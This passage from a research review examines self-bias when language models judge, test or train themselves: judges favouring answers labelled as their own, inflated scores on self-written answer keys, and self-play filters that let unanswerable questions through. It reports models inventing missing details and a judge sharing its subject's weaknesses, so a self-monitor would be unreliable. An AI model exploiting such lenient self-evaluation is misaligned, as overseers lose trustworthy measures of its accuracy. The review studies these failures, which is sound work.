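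This does not establish that recognising its own text causes a model to rate that text higher. In both the recognition task and the quality question, the model chooses between two summaries. A model trained to pick its own summary might keep picking it when the question changes, even if recognition plays no part in its judgement of quality. The control tasks have the same format, but they don't rule this out because none of them directly rewards the model for choosing its own text.

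Results for individual summaries are also mixed. Panickssery and colleagues measured whether a model's confidence that a summary was better rose with its confidence that it had written the summary. They used a rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$), which is 1 when the two orders match perfectly. On one collection, training on recognition raised the correlation from 0.41 to 0.74 for GPT-3.5 but lowered it from 0.73 to 0.58 for Llama 2. If recognition drives preference, one might have expected the correlation to rise for both. The researchers describe their results as initial evidence for causation, not proof. They also had no human ratings to show whether the preferred summaries were better.

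*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) tested whether disguising the text removes a judge model's preference for its own answers. Replacing words with synonyms reduced this preference. Mahbub and Feng then had the judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers would be in the judge's style. They expected this to remove the remaining cues to authorship, but the judge became better at recognizing its own answer and chose it over better ones more often.

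Mahbub and Feng think that once style no longer distinguishes the answers, the judge favours the one it agrees with. If so, a judge may identify an answer as its own because it matches what the judge would have written, and recognition would result from that match instead of causing the preference. The same doubt applies to Pombal and colleagues' finding that judges favoured their own outputs much more when they identified them as their own. On programming problems, their measure reached 1.88 for those outputs.

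### Labels that name the author

Researchers can avoid this difficulty by telling the judge who wrote an answer, because they can then change the label without changing the answer. Panickssery and colleagues tried correct and swapped labels on summaries from two collections of articles. On one collection, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched to the summary labelled as their own, even when the label was false. The labels had no clear effect on either model with the other collection, or on Llama 2 with either collection.

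*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test with no model-written text in its material. Ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, were given a pool of 200 one-sentence ideas about a story's events, characters, setting and style. Each model chose 20 ideas that would work well in one story, and repeated this 30 times. Since all the models chose from the same sentences, wording could not reveal which model had made a selection. The selections still differed enough for a simple classifier to identify the model about 51% of the time, where guessing would give 10%.

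The models first scored all the selections, without labels, on a scale of 1 to 7 for four qualities, such as originality and coherence. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher scores on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest difference, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. The researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave nearly every selection one of two adjacent scores. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points. In a second analysis with all ten judges, the average effect was also not significant, but the judges differed widely, so some may still favour their own selections while others mark theirs down.

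For the second experiment, the researchers paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally, one by the judge's own model and one by another. The judge scored each of them separately, once with the label "your own selection" and once with a label attributing it to "another language model". The average scores were:

| Actual author | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
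|---|---|---|
| The judge's model | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own than to selections labelled as another model's. The label made a difference of about 0.43 points, while the actual author made almost none. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six judges gave higher scores with the "own" label and lower scores with the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their scores with the "own" label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores with the "other" label. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores with both labels, but less with the "own" label.

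Chae and colleagues argue that these results count against predictability as a cause of self-preference, since a judge's selections should have been the most familiar to it. They may be right about this task, but they did not measure perplexity, and none of the judges had written the sentences. A judge might well find its own phrasing familiar but not the sentences it selected from other people's writing.

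A repeat of the label experiment used research proposals that the models had written and another model had rewritten in a uniform style. The "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points out of 10 and novelty scores by slightly more, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12, so it did not make judges more generous on every criterion. Neither this task nor the earlier one had answers that a computer could check, and it remains unclear whether such a label would lead a judge to accept a wrong sum.

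### The same error in the model's own turn

A chat model reads a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or the model's, and a researcher can write words into the model's turn and let the model continue from there. Tsui's main experiment put the same wrong sums in the user's turn and in the model's. One model stopped without correcting "1 + 1 is 3" when it appeared in the model's turn, but explained that the answer is 2 when it appeared in the user's.

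Tsui calculated how much accuracy the model loses when the error is in its own turn:

$$\text{gap} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{error in the model's turn})}{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{same error in the user's turn})}$$

A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error, but 20% of the time after an error in its own turn, has a gap of 75%, measured as the relative drop in accuracy. The average gap across 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. Tsui calls this the "Self-Correction Blind Spot", but these models can detect the error when it comes from the user, so they are failing to use knowledge they have rather than acting on a false belief.

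Tsui attributes the gap to the data that developers use to turn a raw language model into an assistant. Most answers in that data contain no corrections, so it gives the model few examples of correcting a mistake. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the gap by 89.3% on average, without any training. Tsui also trained one Llama model on 5,306 examples that included corrections, which reduced its gap by 76%. The model got better at correcting mathematical errors even though nearly all of those examples were about other subjects, so it had probably learned a habit of checking rather than new mathematics.

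Tsui found that internal activity in two of the models differed depending on whether they read an error in the user's turn or in their own. Shifting the activity towards the pattern for a user's error made the models correct more of their own errors. This suggests that whose turn an error is in affects whether the models check for it. But the models also respond to a user's error in a new reply, while they have to correct their own mid-answer, and the design cannot separate the effect of this difference from the effect of the role.

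Models trained to reason at length had a small gap or none, and some did slightly better when the error was in their own turn, so the effect probably matters less for newer reasoning models. It also matters less for a separate judge, which usually reads the answer as part of a new request.

### Judges with a shared character

Two models can also share a character, meaning the values and dispositions that developers train into them. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, worried that the model best placed to monitor another might be one built on the same base model, which could have the same weaknesses. In Garg's experiment, models trained to have different characters judged the same stories, and the judge's character changed the scores. But judges only slightly favoured stories by models that shared their character or family. They were also no better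 at recognizing the author's character when the author came from their own family.

This was a small experiment on stories, which have no correct answer, so it provides little evidence about errors of fact. A judge's character could still influence training without any favouritism. If a judge gave higher scores to stories with sentimental endings, regardless of the author, a model trained on those scores would learn to write such endings.

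### Anonymous answers and related judges

Removing the author's name removes the effect of the label, and putting the answer in a new request probably removes most of the effect of having it appear in the model's own turn. Neither changes the judge's knowledge, the phrasing it assigns high probability or the preferences that come from its character. The judge may still recognize its own text from style or content.

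A different model with similar training is likely to share many of the same false beliefs, a similar taste in phrasing, and perhaps a similar character. It may also mistake the first model's text for its own, as Llama 2's difficulty with the GPT summaries suggests. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models from their own family and models that behave like them. Its experiment, in which no judge scores its own answers, tests whether predictability explains the preference for a judge's own family. It measures how much that preference changes after adjusting for the probability the judge assigns to each answer.

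When a loop compares several answers by one model, the effect of a label largely cancels out, but a false belief still favours "Mercury" over "Venus" even though the same model wrote both. Predictable phrasing may add to the problem, since the answer the model gives nine times out of ten is probably also more familiar to it.

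## When the same model writes the question and the answer key

A developer can avoid a lenient judge by having a program check whether each answer exactly matches the answer key. But a model that has wrongly learned that Mercury is the hottest planet will probably put "Mercury" in the key when it writes a question about it. When the model then answers the question, it will probably say "Mercury" again, and the program will mark it correct.

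### How repeated mistakes raise a score

Suppose a model writes a test of 100 questions and can answer 70 of them correctly. Its answer key is right for those 70 and wrong for the other 30. The model then takes the test without seeing the key. It answers the 70 correctly again, repeats the key's mistake on 20 of the other questions, and makes a different mistake on the last 10, so it scores 90.

A second model is equally able, but its errors are independent of the first model's. It correctly answers 49 of the 70 questions with right keys, or 70%. It also correctly answers 21 of the 30 questions with wrong keys, but gets no marks for them. If each question has three wrong options and the model picks among them at random when it errs, an average of three of its nine mistakes on those 30 questions match the key, which brings its score to 52.

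| Model | Right keys matched | Wrong keys matched | Score | Truly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer of the test | 70 | 20 | 90 | 70 |
| Equally able model | 49 | 3 | 52 | 70 |

The model that wrote the test gains 20 points from its mistakes. The other model loses 21 points for correct answers and gains 3 for mistakes, so two equally good models score 38 points apart.

A model that writes its own test gets an inflated score only if it repeats its mistakes. If a model gives answer $y$ to a question with probability $p(y)$, two independent attempts agree with probability $\sum_y p(y)^2$. A model that is right 70% of the time on every question, and spreads its errors evenly over three wrong answers, would match its own key with probability $0.7^2 + 3 \times 0.1^2 = 0.52$. It would do no better on its own test than the outsider did. The inflation comes from errors like those that *Too Consistent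 to Detect* (2025) calls self-consistent, where the model's default answer is wrong and 15 random samples all share its meaning.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, who are a different team from the one behind *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, prove a general version of this. For $T$ models, they compare the average agreement when each model answers against its own key ($E_1$) with the average over all pairings of key writer and solver ($E_2$):

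$$E_1 - E_2 = \frac{1}{2T^2}\sum_{i,j}\sum_{y}\left[p_i(y) - p_j(y)\right]^2 \geq 0$$

The difference is zero only if all the models answer with the same probabilities. The result holds on average, but not for every model. For example, a model that gives one answer 60% of the time and a second answer 40% of the time matches its own key 52% of the time, but it would match 60% of the time if the key came from a model that always gives the first answer.

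Real models don't make independent errors, which changes the outsider's score. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with one third for random choice. More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even if they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a figure of 87% among the models that fail a question. If the outsider in the example failed the same 30 questions as the first model and chose the same wrong answer on 60% of them, it would score 88 instead of 52. Its score would be inflated almost as much as the first model's, so comparing the two would hardly reveal the inflation.

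Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for all the others. Models less accurate than the key writer scored higher than they should have, especially if they came from the same company as the key writer. More accurate models scored lower than they should have, because they got no credit for correct answers to questions the key writer had got wrong.

### Measuring the bias in Silencer

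A raw score on a self-written test is hard to interpret, because generated tests differ in difficulty. As *SHELF* (2026) reports, Gill and colleagues had models write versions of two reading-comprehension tests, and the results were valid but easier for models than the human-written originals. Yuan and colleagues therefore divide a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of $K$ reference models on the same test:

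$$\text{relative score}(M) = \frac{R(M)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(M_k^{\text{ref}})}$$

Their measure of self-bias is the model's relative score on the test it wrote minus its relative score on a test that people wrote and answered. If every reference model scored the same as the outsider in the worked example, the writer's self-bias would be $90/52 - 70/70 = 0.73$.

Seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and QwQ-32B, wrote tests and took one another's. The human-made counterparts to these tests were MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. These figures are ratios, so if the reference models averaged 60%, a self-bias of 0.103 would equal about six percentage points of accuracy.

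Some of the models did relatively worse on nearly all the generated tests than on the human-made one. The researchers checked statistically for contamination, where a model has seen test questions in training, and found signs of it in two models for MATH and four for MMLU-Pro. Contamination inflates a model's score on the human-made test, which makes its self-bias look too small. The average self-bias across the seven models should be less affected, because they were also the reference models in this experiment, so their relative scores on the human-made test average 1 regardless of what they have memorized.

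To find out where the bias comes from, the researchers changed one ingredient of a test at a time.

| Source of bias | Questions | Answer key | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys | Human-written | Written by the model | 0.0921 (67%) | 0.0545 (80%) |
| Question domain | Written by the model, reworded by o3-mini | Written by o3-mini | 0.0247 (18%) | 0.0077 (11%) |
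| Wording | Human-written, reworded by the model | Human-written | 0.0205 (15%) | 0.0061 (9%) |
| Whole effect | Written by the model | Written by the model | 0.1032 | 0.0575 |

The percentages are shares of the sum of the three parts, which is larger than the whole effect by a third in mathematics and a fifth in language understanding. Wrong keys alone produce a bias 89% as large as the whole effect in mathematics and 95% as large in language understanding. One possible reason for the excess is that the researchers measured the effect of wrong keys on human-written questions. A model that chooses its own questions may avoid some that it can't answer, and would then write fewer wrong keys.

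The figure for question domain is the least certain. Measuring it called for people to reword and answer the generated questions, which would have been too much work, so the researchers used OpenAI's o3-mini instead. If o3-mini shares some of a model's mistakes, their agreement counts toward the effect of domain when it really comes from another wrong answer key. The other two parts don't have this problem because they use existing human-made keys.

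Question choice and wording had small effects in these English-language tests, but they may matter more in languages that a model writes poorly. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts to be translated into English from languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. A separate program scored the translations without using an answer key or the models' own judgement. Each model still ranked slightly higher on its own texts than on the other models' texts, by 0.09 to 0.24 places out of three. When the models also graded the translations, the advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places.

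Xu and colleagues link the advantage to repetitive writing. More than a fifth of the Gemini texts in a sample kept repeating the same phrases, and a model translated its own repetitive texts better than its rivals did. Selecting the most varied texts reduced the advantage for all three models. They found little bias in translation out of English, where all three models write varied text.

### Pooling tests from several writers

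Yuan and colleagues' remedy, called Silencer, combines several models. The models pool their lists of topics before writing questions, and a randomly chosen model rewords each question. The model that wrote the question then receives the other models' answers and reasoning, and either keeps or changes its answer key. The method merges the models' tests, giving more weight to those whose results correlate well with the merged test's results. Since the weights alter the merged test, the method recalculates both until they settle.

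The researchers tried this on three subjects with two ways of generating tests. On average, self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009, and the correlation between models' scores on the generated and human-made tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

Most of the reduction in self-bias came from merging the tests. With one of the two generation methods, self-bias in mathematics started at 0.121 and was still 0.100 after the models had pooled topics, reworded questions and revised keys. Merging the tests with equal weights reduced it to 0.022, and adjusting the weights reduced it to 0.014. Revising the keys was aimed at the largest source of bias, but on its own it lowered self-bias only to 0.111. The models may have left most wrong keys in place, since the share of correct keys, as judged by o3-mini, rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%.

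Merging questions from several models into one test dilutes the advantage each model gets from answer keys that contain its own mistakes. In a test written by seven models, a model's own mistakes can affect the keys for only about a seventh of the questions, and the other writers' wrong keys affect its rivals too. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it doesn't correct the keys.

### Tests written from documents

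Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, report no advantage for models answering questions they wrote themselves. They gave 13 models passages from 12 collections of texts. Each model wrote a question about a passage, along with the correct answer and an explanation. Models then answered the questions without seeing the passages, and another model compared their open-ended answers with the key. Models rarely got their highest score on the questions they had written. The researchers also varied the grader and found that its ability mattered more than whether it was grading its own answers, which it showed no strong tendency to favour.

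The passage could well explain the difference. A model that reads "Venus is the hottest planet" will probably copy that into the key, even if it would have answered "Mercury" from memory. If it later answers "Mercury" without the passage, its answer is marked wrong. The passage can also make the remaining errors less harmful. If the model misreads a passage and puts a wrong date in the key, it is not especially likely to give the same wrong date without the passage.

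But giving the model a passage doesn't keep all of its own beliefs out of the answer key. The researchers checked 120 question-answer pairs that a newer model, gpt-oss-120b, had written from textbooks, and accepted 111. In one rejected pair, the passage mentioned only "an oxide layer" on stainless steel, and the model wrote "chromium oxide", which is correct but didn't come from the passage. In another, about a person bending forward against a wall, the model worked out the torque incorrectly. Reasoning errors like this can recur without the passage, and they are probably more common in mathematics, where a textbook rarely contains the answer to a newly written problem.

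The two studies also measured different things. Majurski and Matuszek compared raw accuracy, which depends on how hard each test is. One of the models that wrote their questions, gpt-4.1-mini, included so much detail that nearly every model scored close to 100%. Suppose a model scores 80% on its own test, where the others average 70%, and 95% on an easy test, where the others also average 95%. It scores higher on the easy test but has a clear advantage over the others only on its own, and Yuan and colleagues' ratio would show that advantage. Majurski and Matuszek themselves recommend mixing questions from several models to avoid what they call a known slight self-bias.

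*RoleConflictBench* (2025), which tests how models respond to situations with conflicting social roles, is also inconclusive about whether models do better on questions they wrote. GPT-4.1 wrote one version of the benchmark and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote another. Gemini did best on both, which the researchers take as evidence against an advantage for the writer. But Gemini could lead on both versions even if each model had a small advantage on the version it wrote.

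A document can help keep the answer key accurate only if the answers come from the document. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) have a model write two conversations about a document and plant a flaw in one of them. Other models must identify the worse conversation, the turn with the flaw and the type of flaw. The key records the flaw that the model writing the conversations was told to plant. If it plants a different one by mistake, the key is wrong and can't be corrected from the document, so the researchers have a separate model check each pair first.

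Majurski and Matuszek did not run their method without the passages, so they can't show that the passages removed the bias. A direct test would have the same models write questions on the same topics with and without a passage, and would then compare the models' relative scores.

### When the key becomes a training target

A wrong answer key distorts a test score, and if the key is used in training, the solver is also rewarded for matching it. In the worked example, the writer would receive 90 rewards, 20 of them (22%) for wrong answers. The outsider would receive 52, three of them (about 6%) for wrong answers. A reward is therefore more likely to reinforce a mistake when the same model is both proposer and solver.

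If the writer learned to match its key perfectly, its score would rise from 90 to 100, but it would still be right on only 70 questions. A developer who measured progress on questions from the same source would see the score rise even though the model hadn't become more accurate. A better solver that started out right on 80 questions would drop to 70 if it learned to match the key on all of them. The same can happen with a key made from the model's majority answer.

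The harm from a wrong answer in the key depends on the training method. If the developers train the solver to reproduce the key, the solver learns every wrong answer in it. With group-relative rewards, a wrong answer changes the model only when some of the solver's attempts match it and others don't. Training then makes any correct answers among the other attempts less likely.

Silencer's most effective step, merging questions from seven writers, makes a test fairer but would not prevent this. If about 11% of the keys are still wrong, a solver trained on the merged questions would receive wrong targets at about that rate. Fewer of those errors would be the solver's own mistakes, though, so it would match the wrong answers less often at the start of training.

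A proposer that must write a key may also avoid difficult questions. Xu and colleagues compared texts that a model wrote alone with texts it wrote together with a reference translation. On the Bemba texts, Gemini's translation error score fell from 8.49 to 2.73 when the model also had to write the reference, and the other two models' scores fell slightly. The researchers conclude that the models chose texts they could translate well. In training, a proposer that did this would write fewer wrong keys, but it would also leave out the questions the solver could learn most from.

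Giving the proposer a passage and hiding it from the solver seems more promising for factual questions, because the key can then contain something the model hasn't already learned. The nine pairs that Majurski and Matuszek rejected, 7.5% of their sample, would enter training unless something removed them. Not all nine had wrong answers, since two of the computer science questions failed because they referred to a passage that the solver would not be given.

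## How unanswerable and irrelevant questions get past the model's own filter

Models that write their own training questions produce many that refer to a passage the solver never sees. A better answer key doesn't help, because nobody could work out the answer from the question alone. The models also write many sound questions that are irrelevant to what the developers want to teach. Developers rely on a filter to keep both kinds out of the training set, but a filter based on the model's own judgement, or on how often its answers agree, lets many of them through and can even favour them.

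### Kinds of bad question

The simplest kind of unanswerable question leaves out information needed to answer it. For example, a question might ask when a train that leaves at 2 pm will reach a town 240 kilometres away, without giving the train's speed.

A question with a false premise assumes something untrue. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) gives an example based on a passage about a Scottish election in which many of the Labour Party's key figures were "not returned to parliament". The question is whose key figures did return.

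Other questions have several valid answers. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) adapts a competition problem in which consecutive positive integers are written on a blackboard and someone erases one. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the solver must find the erased number. In the original, the integers start at 1 and the answer is 7. The paper removes that condition, so 21, 37 and 40 are also valid. For example, erasing 37 from the integers 27 to 44 gives the right average. One model assumed that there were 18 integers and answered 37. A model trained to recognize such questions replied that it didn't know because infinitely many combinations were possible, although there are only four.

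A question can also have an answer that its source passage doesn't contain. If the passage describes the atmosphere of Venus and the question is who first measured the planet's temperature, the model has to answer from memory.

An off-topic question may have a clear and correct answer, so a judge can't recognize the problem without knowing what the training is for. A question about French rivers would be fine in a geography course, but it is off topic if the developers want practice with linear equations.

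Even people can find it hard to tell whether a question is answerable. Song and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o turn answerable competition problems into unanswerable ones, and two of the researchers checked samples by hand. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. After settling their differences, they found that o3-mini had followed the instructions 87% of the time and GPT-4o 67% of the time. Some of GPT-4o's questions were still answerable.

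### The filters in use

The filters that need the least compute apply fixed rules. *Search Self-play* (2025), in which a model writes questions with the help of a search tool, drops questions that are empty or very short, that contain their own answer, or that the model wrote without searching. Rules like these would not remove a question that is unanswerable because it leaves out a train's speed.

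Some systems have a model rate each question. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, a frozen copy of the starting model scores each generated theorem for its relevance to a problem the solver has not yet solved and for how cleanly it is stated. The proposer's reward is this score multiplied by a difficulty score, so the reward is high only when both scores are high.

A gate can also have the model answer the question again and keep the question only if the two answers match. *Search Self-play* gives the solver the documents that the proposer found, mixed with unrelated ones, and checks whether the solver reaches the proposer's answer. This can catch questions that the documents don't support, unless the solver fills the gap from memory. Without documents, the check only compares two attempts by the same model, so the question about the train passes whenever both attempts assume the same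 speed.

Difficulty filters keep questions that the solver gets right only some of the time. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) describes a system that gives the solver eight attempts at each problem and keeps the problem if between one and seven succeed. These problems have already passed separate verification, so a failed attempt is a real failure. A loop without an outside check has to filter by agreement between answers instead of success. R-Zero, a 2025 system that trains on majority answers, keeps a question if between 30% and 80% of the solver's answers agree.

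### Why middling agreement lets bad questions in

Suppose the solver attempts the question about the train four times and earns rewards under the majority rule that Chen and colleagues use in *Self-Questioning Language Models*. The last column shows the group-relative advantage.

| Answer | Speed the solver assumed | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pm | 120 km/h | 1 | +1 |
| 4 pm | 120 km/h | 1 | +1 |
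| 5 pm | 80 km/h | 0 | −1 |
| Cannot be determined | None | 0 | −1 |

Two of the four answers match, so the question counts as neither too easy nor too hard, and the proposer receives its full reward. Training then makes the proposer more likely to leave out the speed in future questions. It also makes the solver more likely to invent a speed and less likely to give the only correct reply, which is that the question can't be answered.

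If the solver gives these three answers with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, the question passes the filter 93% of the time, since it fails only when all four attempts agree. "Cannot be determined" is the single most common answer in about 14% of cases. A sound question that the solver answers correctly 95% of the time would pass only about 19% of the time, because the solver would usually get all four attempts right and the filter would reject the question as too easy.

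The filter looks for disagreement among the solver's answers, which can mean that a question is difficult or that the solver is filling in missing information differently each time. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) draws a similar distinction. A model's uncertainty about its answer is the usual signal for deciding when it should decline to answer, but separating answerable from unanswerable questions required a different signal in all five models tested, which had 2 to 14 billion parameters.

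Whether a filter improves the training set depends on how often it keeps each kind of question. If a share $v$ of the generated questions are valid, and the filter keeps a fraction $k_{\text{valid}}$ of those and $k_{\text{invalid}}$ of the rest, the valid share afterwards is

$$v' = \frac{v\,k_{\text{valid}}}{v\,k_{\text{valid}} + (1-v)\,k_{\text{invalid}}}$$

This is lower than $v$ whenever the filter keeps invalid questions at a higher rate than valid ones.

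Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Questioning the Questions* that R-Zero's filter does that. They took 200 questions from each of the first five rounds of training and had GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model, decide which were valid. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Among the fifth-round questions that the filter kept, only 27.6% were valid. By the formula above, the filter kept invalid questions about 1.7 times as often as valid ones.

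To see whether invalid questions matter, Li and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model on two versions of the same 1,273 questions. Both versions contained the same 766 valid questions. The remaining 507 were invalid in one version, and in the other, GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired them while trying to keep the subject and difficulty the same. The model averaged 46.2% on seven mathematics tests before training, 46.5% after training on the version with invalid questions, and 49.9% after training on the repaired version. The stronger model's rewriting may also have improved the questions in other ways, so the 3.4-point difference may not be entirely due to validity.

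### How often models answer questions that have no answer

In the example about the train, one reply in four was a refusal. Real refusal rates depend heavily on the model and the kind of question. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. A reply counts as an abstention if it avoids a definite answer, for example by admitting ignorance or pointing out what is missing. The unanswerable questions include those with missing information or false premises, matters of opinion, questions about recent events, and questions to which nobody knows the answer.

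The models abstained almost every time on one set of questions with unknown answers, but almost never on a set of medical questions that left out necessary details. Among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, the larger ones were hardly better on average.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining from unanswerable questions. In two reasoning models, abstention was 24% lower on average than in the ordinary models they were built from. It fell even on mathematics and science questions, where reasoning models usually do best. Allowing one of the models to reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention on unanswerable ones stayed the same or fell. The reasoning often contained expressions of doubt, but the model still gave a definite answer.

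These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the small Llama model that classified the replies agreed with human labels only 88% of the time. Newer models still vary widely in how often they abstain. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tests models on questions whose answers lie in pages published after a cut-off date. Without a search tool, GPT-5 mini correctly abstained 43.0% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 3.7% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash also attempted 97.6% of the questions it could be expected to answer, so it rarely abstained from anything. With documents from a single search, both models abstained correctly about 70% of the time. These questions have answers that the models could not know, so the results are more relevant to questions without support in a source than to faulty mathematics problems.

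Song and colleagues tested how reinforcement learning affects refusals. They trained four models on about 40,000 competition problems with known answers and told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. Since every problem had an answer, this reply never earned a reward. After training, all four models refused far less often. The researchers then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions, for which only a refusal earned the reward. The table gives refusal rates on separate unanswerable word problems and accuracy on AMC23, a set of 40 answerable competition problems.

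| Model | Refusals, ordinary training | Refusals, 10% unanswerable | AMC23, ordinary training | AMC23, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 55% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 57% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 15% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 57% | 47% |

Three of the models learned to refuse, and the improvement carried over to factual questions about things nobody can know. Learning to refuse lowered their scores by three to eight points on AMC23, though usually by less on the other four tests of answerable mathematics. The smallest model lost ten points on AMC23 and barely learned to refuse.

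A self-play loop is likely to have the same effect as the ordinary training in this experiment, because it rewards a refusal only when that is the most common answer. The solver may therefore get worse at judging questions while the proposer learns to write more unanswerable ones.

Part of the problem seems to be that models can detect that a question may be unanswerable and still try to answer it. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave Song and colleagues' unanswerable problems to five reasoning models and told them to reply "I don't know" if information was missing. The models did so for between 17% and 54% of the problems. In other cases they invented the missing details, or kept reasoning until they ran out of space. When Liu and colleagues interrupted the models that kept reasoning and asked for an answer at once, the models correctly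 replied "I don't know" at some point on more than half of these problems.

Repeated interruptions give a model several chances to say that a problem is unanswerable, so the researchers also asked it to explain why. The models often gave the right reason, but the request had already included the conclusion. Liu and colleagues got better evidence by training simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. By the end of the reasoning, most classifiers could tell answerable from unanswerable problems with more than 80% accuracy, though they may have partly learned to recognize o3-mini's editing. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* describes a similar conflict in Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral. On the question about the Scottish election, the components that the researchers associate with the decision to answer or abstain clearly favoured abstaining, while the model's overall output slightly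 favoured answering.

Liu and colleagues then monitored this internal activity and prompted the model to abstain when the activity indicated that a problem was unanswerable. Abstention rose to between 61% and 78%, and accuracy on answerable problems fell by at most 2.5 points. A filter might use the same signal, but they did not test this in a loop where a model trains on its own questions.

### Tests of models filtering their own questions

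Few studies have directly tested whether a model can filter its own questions. Most of the evidence on abstention comes from questions that people or other models wrote. It may not apply to a proposer in training, which may come to write questions with the flaws that its own solver overlooks.

Li and colleagues again provide the most direct test. They set aside 297 questions from R-Zero's training sets and asked the solver from each round to answer the valid ones and reject the others. Over ten rounds, R-Zero's solver never rejected more than 26% of the invalid questions, and in its worst round it rejected 10%. It would therefore have filtered questions poorly even with explicit instructions to look for flaws.

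Li and colleagues built an alternative called R-Quest. They first trained the solver on questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had labelled valid or invalid. In the loop, the solver attempts each new question nine times, and the gate drops the question if the solver labels it invalid in more than half of those attempts. The proposer also receives a negative reward for such questions, and the solver continues to train on some of the original labelled examples.

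After ten rounds, this solver rejected 86.4% of the invalid questions. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on valid and invalid questions, was 72.9%. It must therefore have accepted only about 59.5% of the valid questions:

$$2 \times 72.9 - 86.4 \approx 59.5$$

It caught most of the bad questions but also rejected about four in ten good ones. These figures come from single attempts, and the actual gate, which uses a vote of nine, may do better. If the proposer can easily write more questions, wrongly rejecting one is also less harmful than training on a bad one, unless the rejected questions are the difficult ones that the solver most needs.

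The proposer's questions also improved. From the fourth round on, GPT-5.6-Sol rated between 94.5% and 97.5% of the unfiltered questions as valid. But GPT-5.6-Sol had also supplied the labels used to train the solver to recognize valid questions. If GPT-5.6-Sol misses some kind of flaw, the solver may have learned to miss it too, and training would not discourage the proposer from producing it.

On mathematics tests, R-Quest's best average over five rounds was 51.6%. It was 50.3% when the researchers removed the validity check but kept a separate check for repetition, and 49.9% when they kept the validity judge frozen. These differences are small. In programming and general reasoning, the version with the frozen judge did better than the version with no validity check. The validity check mattered more over ten rounds, because scores eventually collapsed without it.

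R-Quest's solver learned to recognize bad questions from GPT-5.6-Sol's labels. The loop needs no stronger model once it is running, but R-Quest doesn't show that a model can learn to recognize bad questions by itself.

The frozen judge in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* also needed outside help. The researchers gave it 2,048 correctly formatted examples from GPT-4.1 mini and refined its instructions after reading theorems from a long trial run and noting their flaws. Without the judge, more than 80% of the proposer's theorems eventually had long conclusions made of statements joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the theorems the researchers wanted to solve. The solver could prove more of the theorems written without the judge than of those written with its guidance, but they were less useful as practice.

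With the judge, the projected share of target theorems that the solver would prove rose from 65.5% to 67.1%. The projections come from fitted curves, and the fits varied by up to 1.1 points. Relating each generated theorem to a particular unsolved one seems to have mattered more. When the researchers removed both this link and the judge, the proposer wrote plenty of difficult theorems, but the solver did no better on its targets than with no generated theorems. A computer checked every proof, so the judge only had to assess whether a theorem was worth proving, not whether its proof was correct.

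### Questions that the proposer never writes

A filter can only select from the questions it receives. If the proposer keeps writing questions about the same few ideas, even a perfect filter will let through only a narrow set of valid questions.

Li and colleagues found that three types of problem made up 59.5% of the questions in a sample from R-Zero's fifth training set. R-Zero penalizes repetition, but it groups questions by shared wording, and the most common type of problem was split across 22 groups. Each question's penalty is proportional to the size of its group, so if 44 questions of one type fall into 22 groups of two, each receives 1/22 of the penalty it would have received in a single group.

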